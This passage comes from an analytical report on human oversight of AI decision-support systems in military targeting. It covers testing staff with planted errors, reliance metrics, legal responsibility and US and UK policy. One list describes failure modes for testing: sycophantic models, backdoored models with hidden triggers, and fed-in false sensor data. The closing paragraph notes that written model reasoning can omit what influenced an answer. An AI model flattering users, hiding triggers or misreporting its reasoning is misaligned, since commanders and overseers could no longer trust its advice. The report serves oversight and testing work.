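CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, which had supplied the original information, responded to its questions. The sources do not name the officials who caught the mistake, and Keating points out that CNN's story does not explain how they found it. The incident therefore shows that late human review can work, but not whether it worked this time because of a standard procedure, one officer's suspicion, or something else.

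The third step may have done the most damage. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the standard format made the finding look like the documents commanders normally trust. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it is less clearly true of the commanders, who could hardly have trusted a machine too much if they thought they were reading an ordinary report. They needed to know how the analyst had produced the finding, and they needed to see the cargo list with it.

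Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that careless analysts existed before chatbots. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts are also under pressure to produce reports faster, and one source said similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that the government has no single standard for checking AI output. A headquarters therefore can't assume that the level below has checked the output it passes up.

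### When speed saves lives

Delay can also kill people. Suppose enemy guns are killing one soldier every 10 minutes on average, and the software recommends a strike on their supposed position. If the position is right, a 6-minute check would result in an average of 0.6 more soldiers' deaths. If the position is wrong, the strike would kill 12 civilians, and the check would have a 90 per cent chance of preventing this.

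| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Lives the check saves, on average | Lives the delay costs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The check saves more lives than are lost through the delay it causes if more than about 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and fewer if the error rate is lower. The calculation treats all lives alike and leaves out the political effects of killing civilians, but it shows why a rule that fits one situation can be harmful in another. When the target is a fixed building that threatens nobody in the next hour, the delay does almost no harm, so the check is nearly always worthwhile.

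Supporters of these systems also argue that faster analysis leaves more time for the judgements only people should make. War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander in a crowded district who is about to leave his hiding place. A strike would be lawful, but he is in secret ceasefire talks that an attack would almost certainly end. If software had located him, estimated the civilian casualties and found relevant precedents in seconds, people could use the remaining minutes to decide whether to strike at all.

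The article also proposes that AI take part in the review by constantly challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Checks could then take much less effort, if the reviewing AI has separate information. An AI that read only the targeting database would have accepted the school at Minab as a military site, while one that also consulted a public map could have objected. The article concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the system saves.

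Suppose a staff has 600 minutes of working time a day, and software cuts the time needed to prepare each recommendation from 50 minutes to 2. The headquarters must still decide whether to use the saved time for judgement.

| Use of the saved time | Recommendations a day | Preparation for each | Judgement for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the software) | 10 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| More judgement | 10 | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
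| More recommendations | 50 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Many more recommendations, with less judgement | 150 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

All three staffs could truthfully report that the software cut preparation time by 96 per cent. The staff with 50 recommendations examines each one as carefully as before, but if the same share is wrong, it will still make five times as many mistakes.

Existing evidence suggests that organisations tend to use the time saved to produce more. In the Air Force's MASH experiment, one team's captain estimated that the team used the saved time to complete more tasks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. One participant's estimate and one critic's opinion don't establish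 what most headquarters do.

Better evidence would come from records that a planning system could collect automatically:

- The time between the appearance of a recommendation and its approval, at each level of command and for each reviewer, before and after the software arrived. An average is not enough, because a few long reviews can hide many that took seconds.
- The number of recommendations each reviewer handled in an hour, and whether deadlines moved forward when the software became faster.
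- What reviewers did with the time, such as which sources they opened, whom they called and whether they looked at discarded options.
- The share of wrong recommendations that they caught, at the old volume and at the new one.

The last of these matters most, since an officer can leave a recommendation on the screen for an hour without examining it. It is also the hardest to collect, because somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong.

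## Testing whether oversight works

To measure how many wrong recommendations a staff catches, evaluators need exercises in which experts have worked out the answers beforehand and planted some of the mistakes.

### The order of the tests

Suppose an army wants to know whether a headquarters can safely use planning software like the relief column's. It could proceed in seven steps:

1. Test the software alone on scenarios that experts have already solved.
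2. Test the staff alone on comparable scenarios, with maps and telephones but no planning software.
3. Test the two together, with the displays, procedures and deadlines of a real headquarters.
4. Plant known errors at each level of command, and record who catches them and where.
5. Vary the number of recommendations and the time for each, changing one at a time.
6. Repeat the tests after every update to the model or its data.
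7. Keep measuring once the system is in use.

The first two steps provide the baselines, but they aren't enough to calculate the result of the third. Singh (2025) compared several ways of combining people with AI that looks for improvised bombs. The results changed significantly when only the human's part changed and the AI performed as well as before.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) follows a similar order. An AI component has to complete its own tests before engineers connect it to a larger system. They should then add parts gradually and test after each addition, because parts that work alone can behave unexpectedly together. In a layered system, this means testing the operational and brigade software separately before one sets goals for the other.

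The guidebook calls for test participants who are representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked experts ("golden" crews). Evaluators should test tired staffs as well as rested ones, as Hay proposes in his Modern War Institute article. A staff can't solve the same scenario twice, so the staffs should swap methods between two sets of scenarios, as the officers in the CADET experiment did.

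### What to test in the software

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders three questions to ask about any decision-support system. Is the scope of its use well defined? Do its training data support its conclusions? How do its operators understand the output, and what can people and machine do together? The title refers to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia, was told he would destroy a great empire, and lost his own when he attacked.

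Probasco and colleagues criticise early demonstrations that presented language models as all-purpose "battle buddies" that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to vehicles. Operators are likely to use such a system for tasks that nobody has tested. An evaluator therefore needs a list of permitted tasks, a separate score for each, and a record of what the software does when someone asks for a task not on the list. If the planning software has passed its tests only for road convoys, it should refuse to plan a ferry crossing or at least warn the user.

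The second question concerns shift, a difference between the training data and the place of use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston and may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The Department of Defense warns against choosing test data so similar to the training set that they reveal little about new conditions, or so different that the model may fail without teaching evaluators much. For the relief column, evaluators could change one thing at a time, starting with the season, then the region, then the enemy's habits.

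Such tests depend on simulations that may be wrong. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of tactical or operational combat have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Engineers can check a simulated missile against a real launch, but they have much less real-world evidence for checking a simulated enemy commander.

The 2024 framework covers enemies who hide or mislead, but it has little on attacks against the software itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, bring the list up to date for systems built on the most capable commercial models. The failures they describe have occurred in experiments with such models, which does not establish how often they would occur in a headquarters. Three of them need different tests:

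- An enemy may feed the system false sensor data. Officers playing the enemy can receive a fixed number of decoys, and the evaluators can measure how often the decoys change the recommended plan.
- A model may tell its users what they want to hear. The evaluators can run a scenario twice, once with a note that the general prefers the coast road, and compare the recommendations.
- Someone may have tampered with the model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary testing cannot rule this out, because the model passes as long as the trigger is absent. The army has to control who trains and changes the model, and keep watching it in use.

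Testing calibration also requires many cases. Suppose the software gives 50 plans a 70 per cent chance of success, and 35 of them succeed in exercises. That matches the forecast exactly, but the true success rate of such plans could still be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. Probasco and colleagues would also change how the system words its forecasts. It could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs, instead of announcing a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. An officer can check the claim about past cases, provided that it includes the number of cases, since 9 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

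The first edition of the official guidebook, from February 2025, leaves the testing of generative AI, including language models, to later editions. When testing a planner that uses generative AI, evaluators should at least ask it each question several times and compare the answers.

### Why the override rate says little

The override rate is easy to collect, but like the acceptance rate, it does not measure how well people oversee the software. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

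| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 50 |
| Total errors | 20 | 100 |

The total counts every override of a right recommendation as an error. That is fair when there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, but it overstates team B's errors if the team replaced one good route with another. Even if all its replacements were equally good, team B would still have followed 50 wrong recommendations.

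Asking reviewers how well they did is no substitute for testing their oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a program that writes software. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

### Two kinds of correct reliance

Better measures require a record of the person's first judgement, the advice and the final decision. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, distinguish two ways to be right when person and machine disagree. Correct self-reliance means keeping a right answer despite wrong advice. Correct AI reliance means giving up a wrong answer for right advice. Each has its own ratio:

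relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both ratios. Suppose two headquarters each judge whether 200 river crossings are usable. In both, the staff's first answer is right for 140 crossings and the software's answer is right for 160.

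| | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 24 of 30 (0.80) | 9 of 30 (0.30) |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 20 of 50 (0.40) | 35 of 50 (0.70) |
| Both right from the start | 110 | 110 |
| Both wrong from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Final answers right | 154 (77%) | 154 (77%) |

Both headquarters reach the same final accuracy, which is better than the staff's own 70 per cent but worse than the software's 80. The first needs to learn when to trust the software more. The second gives up its own right answers too easily, and telling its staff to trust the software more would make that problem worse.

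Only 80 of the 200 cases count towards the ratios. When the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the software or reached the same conclusion independently. The ratios therefore leave out the ten shared mistakes, which the evaluators should report separately.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also hide a weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). An army that added explanations to help people catch mistakes would have seen no measurable improvement.

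There is no agreed standard for what a good score is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions and about ten used the two ratios. Twenty tested novices, and few tracked people's reliance over time. Twenty also had people answer before seeing the advice. Answering first is itself a safeguard, so a headquarters that does not work this way should also run trials without that step and, in those trials, count only the errors in the final decisions.

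### Planting errors at each level

In a layered system, planted errors have to start at different levels, because an error from above reaches the people below as an instruction.

| Level | Planted error | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The goal requires strikes on Thursday, although ceasefire talks start on Friday | An officer questions the date |
| Operational | The software drops the lake crossing because of a false depth on the map | An officer restores the crossing or has someone measure the lake |
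| Tactical | A plan sends 40-tonne vehicles over a bridge that can carry 20 tonnes | An engineer rejects the plan or changes the route |

The operational example is an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not test with the West Point cadets. Evaluators can create more such errors by removing a good option from the software's list and seeing whether anyone notices that it is missing.

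Suppose testers plant 20 errors at the strategic level. Officers there catch nine, the operational headquarters catches three of the remaining 11, and the brigade catches none of the last eight. Together they catch 60 per cent of the errors, but the result shows that the lower levels offer little protection against mistakes from above. Adding another reviewer at the brigade would probably not help unless that person was also told the purpose of the operation and the reasons for its limits.

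Evaluators from outside the staff have to keep the list of planted errors and withdraw each one before it affects real forces. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that airports run during live screening. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells screeners at once when they have found it. A false plan is harder to contain, because other officers may begin moving fuel or vehicles as soon as they see it. In daily use, a headquarters should plant errors only where the software can hold the recommendation back until the evaluators have revealed the mistake.

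### How many planted errors are enough

If a staff misses a share p of all errors, its chance of catching every one of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators want the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible. By convention, they look for the value of p at which a perfect score would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A staff that catches 60 errors out of 60 has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses no more than about 5 per cent of errors like those. The exact numbers are slightly lower than the rule gives, but they rise quickly if the staff misses even one error.

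| Upper bound on the miss rate | Planted errors needed if the staff catches all | Planted errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors in a test could still have a miss rate of about 26 per cent.

If one recommendation in 20 contains a planted error, a test with 60 planted errors needs 1,200 recommendations. Reviewing them at 6 minutes each would take 120 hours for one level of command under one workload. Testing three levels under normal and heavy workloads would take 720 hours. An army that cannot spare that much time can accept a looser bound or concentrate on the level where an error would do most harm.

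The formula also assumes that the planted errors are independent. If 60 plans all depend on the same false map entry, they are closer to one test than to 60, because an officer who notices the entry once will catch them all. Testing only one talented officer, even with 60 errors, also shows little about the officer on the next shift.

### What a good score can hide

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people in laboratory searches can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets when a tenth or fewer of the images contain one. Staff reviewing the recommendations of reliable software are also looking for errors that almost never appear, although reviewing a plan is different from searching a picture. A test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong will therefore probably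 overstate how well staff catch errors in practice.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour that the evaluators want to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared on 10 per cent of screens. The students found it more often when the task also included 50 screens with known targets and feedback. In another experiment with two different targets, detection of each improved more when it made up a larger share of the planted targets. A staff that regularly meets planted errors about bridges may therefore get better at checking bridges but no better at noticing a missing option. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common. If so, a staff may be more alert during a test than a month after it.

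Greater alertness has drawbacks, as Chen and Howe (2016) found with simulated scans in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared planting targets with having two people screen every image. The planted targets raised the share of images with something to find from 4 to 44 per cent, and the participants knew about them. In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5 seconds. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from clear ones. The groups were small, but a headquarters should expect its reviewers to reject more good plans as well as catch more bad ones. A test that counts only the planted errors caught would not show how many good plans were rejected.

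It is also hard to make planted errors realistic. Errors that evaluators invent often look like errors, whereas the outdated entry for the school at Minab looked like any other line in the database. The best material is probably real mistakes discovered later, with the names and dates changed. Probasco and colleagues want units to record such incidents and share them with developers and other users, and evaluators could use the same records in their tests. To check that the planted recommendations are realistic, evaluators can ask officers from another unit to pick them out by style alone. If the officers do better than chance, the errors are too obvious.

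Reviewers will also try harder if they know when they are being tested. It is better to spread planted errors over the year and tell reviewers that one can appear at any time. If the testing is kept secret, officers who discover that they were given false plans may stop trusting the system and the evaluators. Comparing the results with those from an announced exercise would show how much reviewers' scores rise when they know a test is under way.

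### After an update and in daily use

The Department of Defense recommends testing an AI component again after retraining, and tracking the versions of both the model and its data. Retraining can also make the staff's habits outdated. Officers who learned to double-check the old version's bridge loads may keep doing so even though the new version is weak on weather instead.

A change in the data alone can damage people's judgement of when to rely on a system. In a study by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI tool to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the tool was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. Participants became better at judging when to rely on the balanced version as they used it, but the skewed version disrupted this improvement. After an update, an army could automatically rerun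 all the software tests and give the staff a shorter test with new planted errors, because the staff will remember the old ones.

The Department recommends introducing the system in phases and setting thresholds in advance that trigger an intervention once it is in use. Suppose the software is normally wrong 2 per cent of the time. Each week, officers who took no part in the decisions check 50 randomly chosen recommendations thoroughly, and the headquarters stops using the software if four or more are wrong. This rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If an enemy learned to deceive the software and its error rate rose to 10 per cent, the check would have a 75 per cent chance of detecting the change in the first week and a 94 per cent chance within two. Checking only five recommendations a week would take a tenth of the work but would reveal very little.

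Probasco and colleagues want to make such measurement routine by certifying whole units frequently or even continuously. They also want each unit to have an AI safety officer, similar to existing weapons safety officers, to advise operators and document incidents.

### Training, second checks and prompts

If a staff fails its tests, the army needs a remedy that has worked elsewhere, and the evidence for the usual ones is uneven.

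Training is the most common recommendation. Probasco and colleagues suggest classroom study, practice in safe conditions and an examination suited to the operator's role. This is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from experience with other equipment, because the West Point experiment did not vary anyone's training. An army could test whether training helps by training half its teams first and giving both halves the same planted errors.

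An independent second check works only if the second person misses different things. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 9 per cent, but if the second catches just a third of what the first overlooked, 20 per cent get through. Chen and Howe cite an earlier experiment in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, although Becker and colleagues note that other results are more favourable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers' errors may not cancel out because people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias. The second reviewer may therefore need recent practice with more frequent errors, as well as a separate source of information.

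Prompts to consider alternatives have some of the better experimental support. Raees and Papangelis's list of methods that improved reliance includes second opinions and designs that force people to think before accepting advice, though often only one or two studies support each method.

An experiment with 156 participants tested three kinds of prompts for cyber-intelligence work: questions that challenged the AI's output, the generation of alternative scenarios, and help with reasoning about probabilities. The questions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control condition, and they helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. This effect is unusually large for such a simple measure, so an army should repeat the experiment with its own staffs before relying on it. It should also report the two kinds of correct reliance separately. In a layered system, asking "What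 would make this plan fail?" may reveal a weak bridge, but the staff also needs to ask "Which options did the level above reject?"

### Practice without the system

All these remedies assume that the reviewers can still judge a plan. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises it, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to current AI agents and calls for measures that both maintain critical skills over time and help people concentrate in the moment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that officers who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves.

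The argument is convincing, but none of these works measures how fast a planning staff loses its skill. An army can measure this by repeating the staff-alone test every six months. Suppose the staff in the river-crossing example falls from 70 to 60 per cent accuracy without the software but stays at 77 per cent with it. The joint score would not show this loss, and the headquarters would discover it only when the software failed.

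Hay's remedy is for units to train with AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong. He compares this to practising with a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. Switching the software off is the easiest of these conditions to arrange, and it shows whether the staff can still plan by hand. It does not test whether they would notice a fault, because everyone can see that it is off. For that, the software has to stay on and produce a plausible plan that contains a mistake, and the officers have to be able to work out a better one.

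## Who is responsible for an accepted recommendation

Even a staff that does well in tests will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation. If civilians die as a result, only people and states can be held responsible. The ICRC holds that responsibility for a legal judgement rests with the person who made it and with that person's commanders, and that nobody can transfer it to a machine.

### What the law requires

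Suppose the planning software recommends that the relief column shell a farmhouse beside the coast road, because it has marked the house as an enemy observation post. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- **Distinction.** Armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a house or school serves a military purpose, they must presume that it does not.
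- **Proportionality.** Even if the enemy does use the farmhouse, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

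The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the core of these rules also binds them as customary law.

Software can help with all three. It can compare pictures of the farmhouse or estimate how many people are inside, but a commander still has to judge whether three civilian deaths would be excessive relative to the benefit of removing one enemy observer.

### The reasonable commander

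The legal test of a commander's decision is whether a reasonable commander would have made it with the information available at the time. An early example is the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had much of northern Norway's housing and transport destroyed in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because the danger had looked real to him when he gave the order.

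Under this standard, a sincere belief must also be reasonable. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who leaves a scout's report unopened therefore cannot use ignorance of its contents as a defence. Whether a decision was lawful depends on how carefully the commander used the available information, not on the outcome.

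The ICRC considers a single system's output unlikely to be enough to decide whether something is a lawful target, because commanders have to assess the information available from all sources. The table shows how this applies to the farmhouse.

| What the commander knows | Is it reasonable to rely on the software? |
|---|---|
| A drone crew has also watched armed men with radios use the house for two days | Probably, even if the crew later proves to have been mistaken |
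| There is no other source, but a drone could look within 20 minutes and nobody is under fire | No, because a check was feasible |
| There is no other source, shells are hitting the column, and no drone is available | Arguable; less checking is feasible, but doubt still counts against an attack |
| A scout reports children in the yard | No, unless the commander can resolve the contradiction |
| Two reports support the software, but both repeat the same old map | No, if the commander could see that; if not, the fault may lie with whoever prepared the reports |

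Responsibility also depends on how the software has performed in similar conditions and who knew about it. In early tests, the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). A commander who knew those results and relied on the software alone in a snowstorm would have been hard to defend. A commander who had been told only that Maven had passed its tests would have had a better excuse, but that excuse would not have covered whoever withheld the figures.

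Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 houses along the road, 50 of which are observation posts, and the software classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It marks 45 of the posts and 95 of the 950 ordinary houses, so only 32 per cent of the 140 marked houses are posts. A scout then visits the marked houses. If the scout is also right 90 per cent of the time, and the scout's mistakes are independent of the software's, about 81 per cent of the houses the scout confirms will be posts. The Protocol does not specify what percentage is high enough, but a commander who is told only that the software is "90 per cent accurate" is likely to be far too confident that a marked house is a post.

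*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard. A commander needs this kind of information but doesn't need to understand the program's code.

The standard has a weakness in a layered system, because earlier levels control some of the information later levels receive. If software at the operational headquarters drops a report that a family lives in the farmhouse, the brigade commander may act reasonably on what remains and still kill the family. The duty to take precautions covers those who plan an attack as well as those who order it. An inquiry should therefore ask what information was available at each level and who decided what to pass on.

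Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent, not just a mistake, and courts and scholars disagree about when recklessness is enough. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and an army can discipline an officer for carelessness that is not criminal. The ICRC warns that the way decision-support systems work may make it particularly difficult to hold individuals criminally responsible.

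### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Trabucco and Larsen consider it unclear whether this duty covers decision-support systems. They describe four tests from the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who argues that the duty should cover some of these systems. The table shows roughly how her tests apply to three kinds of program.

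| Klonowska's test | Scheduler for aircraft repairs | Shared map of the battlefield | Program that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it make it harder for the state to obey the law of armed conflict? | Unlikely | Yes, if it mislabels civilians | Yes |
| Is it integral to military decisions? | Only to maintenance | Yes | Yes |
| Does it provide intelligence to act on, rather than just present information? | No | Mostly no | Yes |
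| Is it meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield, and able to do so, even indirectly? | Only remotely | Depends on its use | Yes |

On these tests, a program like Gospel would need a review, but a repair scheduler would not. The relief column's planner would fall in between. It resembles the map while it only compares roads, but it becomes a program that recommends targets once it recommends shelling a farmhouse.

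The main objection is that advice is not a weapon. If indirect harm were enough to require a review, a weather forecast or a fuel timetable might need one too, since both can determine when an attack takes place. Klonowska's third test excludes some of these cases, but presenting information can be hard to distinguish from recommending action. For example, if one house is coloured red on a map, users may treat the colour as a recommendation even though the map contains none.

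A lawyer who examined only the software would nearly always find a lawful way to use it, because a staff can always reject bad advice. Klonowska answers that people may follow the advice too readily. The review would then also have to cover how the staff uses the software, including how many recommendations each officer handles and how much time each one gets. A program that is lawful when officers have six minutes and a second source for each target may be unlawful when they have 20 seconds and no second source. Reviewing the software and its use together fits the words "method of warfare" better than reviewing the program alone.

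Trabucco and Larsen also consider acquisition and procurement as a way to obtain assurance about a system. An army could write the same conditions into its purchase contract without waiting for lawyers to settle the meaning of Article 36. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to require legal reviews of decision-support systems. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but it already reviews weapons under its own policy and could extend that policy to these systems. Denmark and the United Kingdom have both joined the Protocol, so for them the dispute is about what Article 36 already requires them to do.

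### Current rules and drafts

Most newer rules on military AI concern weapons. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think officials have neglected such software because those officials assume it leaves human judgement intact.

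The software's users still have a duty to verify a target, however the staff found it. But the directive's specific safeguards do not apply to a program that only recommends, even if its users approve nearly everything it proposes.

Congress has begun to fill the gap with section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which provides for a team from across the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could show how reliable a model is, but not whether a particular officer had time to check its advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime.

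The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. Section 1524 of the House version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this would cover systems for operational planning and target development. Much of a layered system would then fall under the directive. In the same article, retired general Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that Congress may be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improves.

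Section 1647 of the Senate version would require that commanders and operators using military AI for targeting be able to supervise the use of force, step in and stop it. They would also receive training in how to question or override the software. Just Security points out that none of the senators' original bills fully defines meaningful human control, and that the bills give little detail about where in the process human judgement matters most. The power to stop the final strike would not restore an option that the software dropped two levels earlier.

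| Rule | Status | What it means for advisory software |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | Binding on parties to the treaty and on all states respectively | Both apply to the attack, whatever advice came before it |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force since 2012, last updated in 2023 | Outside its scope, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways |
| Section 1533 | US law | A common way to assess AI models |
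| House section 1524 and Senate section 1647 | Proposals as of July 2026 | Human responsibility, testing and training; the House text also asks for traceable decisions |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Voluntary; launched by the United States in 2023 | Training for people who use or approve the use of military AI |
| UN expert group's draft text | Under negotiation | Little, since it concerns lethal autonomous weapons |

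In July, Just Security predicted that both chambers would pass their versions within days. Negotiators then have to agree on a common text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. A headquarters cannot treat either section as a rule until the president signs the common text.

The Political Declaration is the only one of these texts that names automation bias. It calls on states to train people to understand a system's capabilities and limits, partly to reduce that risk. This is sensible, but nobody has properly measured how such training affects military staffs. The declaration also sets no penalty for states that do not provide it.

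The UN negotiations may produce a stronger instrument. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, the United Kingdom has joined a consensus on preparing a new document about how the law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. The participants must still recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Even a binding protocol would probably not cover a program that gives a commander three plans and leaves the choice to a person.

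### Britain's plans for targeting

British policy has a similar gap. The Ministry of Defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but much of its new software will influence the decision before anyone fires a weapon. Its Asgard programme, meant to find and strike targets faster and at greater range, relies heavily on decision support. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry gave 26 companies four-year contracts in January 2026, focused on the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

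The requirement that humans always choose targets may also change. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that defence officials were considering whether to drop it. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* describes a review of the rules on autonomous systems that began in February, and a minister's suggestion that exceptional circumstances might justify removing the human. The UK government still says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

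Britain is expanding its work on military AI through partnerships with Ukraine, agreed in August, and the United States, agreed in September. The Ukrainian partnership gives it battlefield data for training. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for compulsory testing and openness about how the forces use the technology. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) raises a more basic problem, the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, nobody can connect the harm to the recommendation that led to it.

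### What a later inquiry would need

*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion article, reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. After the strike on the school at Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, whether a person had verified it, and at what point people review AI output in general (reproduced in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). With a good record, the Pentagon should have been able to answer these questions in a few minutes.

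An investigator would have to know which model and version produced the recommendation, not only that the staff used Maven. Reports describe Claude as part of the system, and Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, also contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war.

The table lists the minimum for each recommendation, with the farmhouse as the example.

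| Record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Planner 4.2, updated on Monday | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Data and their dates | A map from March and a drone picture from Tuesday | Whether the information was old, and whether anyone could have seen that |
| Discarded options, with scores and reasons | "Bypass the farmhouse: adds 40 minutes" | Whether a safer plan existed, and which level dropped it |
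| Explanation shown | A copy of the screen as the commander saw it | What the commander could reasonably have known |
| Time and checks | Open for 90 seconds; drone picture not opened | Whether a real review was possible, and whether it happened |
| Decision, name and reason | "Approved by Major Lind: radio mast on the roof" | Who judged the target, and on what grounds |

Software can collect the first five automatically. The relief column's planner discarded 66 items across its three stages, so storing a line or two about each would be easy. The commander has to write the reason for the decision when making it, because anyone who knows the result will remember the decision differently. At 30 seconds each, writing the reasons for 1,000 decisions would take a little over eight hours, which is not much time for an operation of that size.

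Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This record shows what an officer could have read, but an inquiry should use it with care because a language model's written reasons often leave out what influenced its answer.

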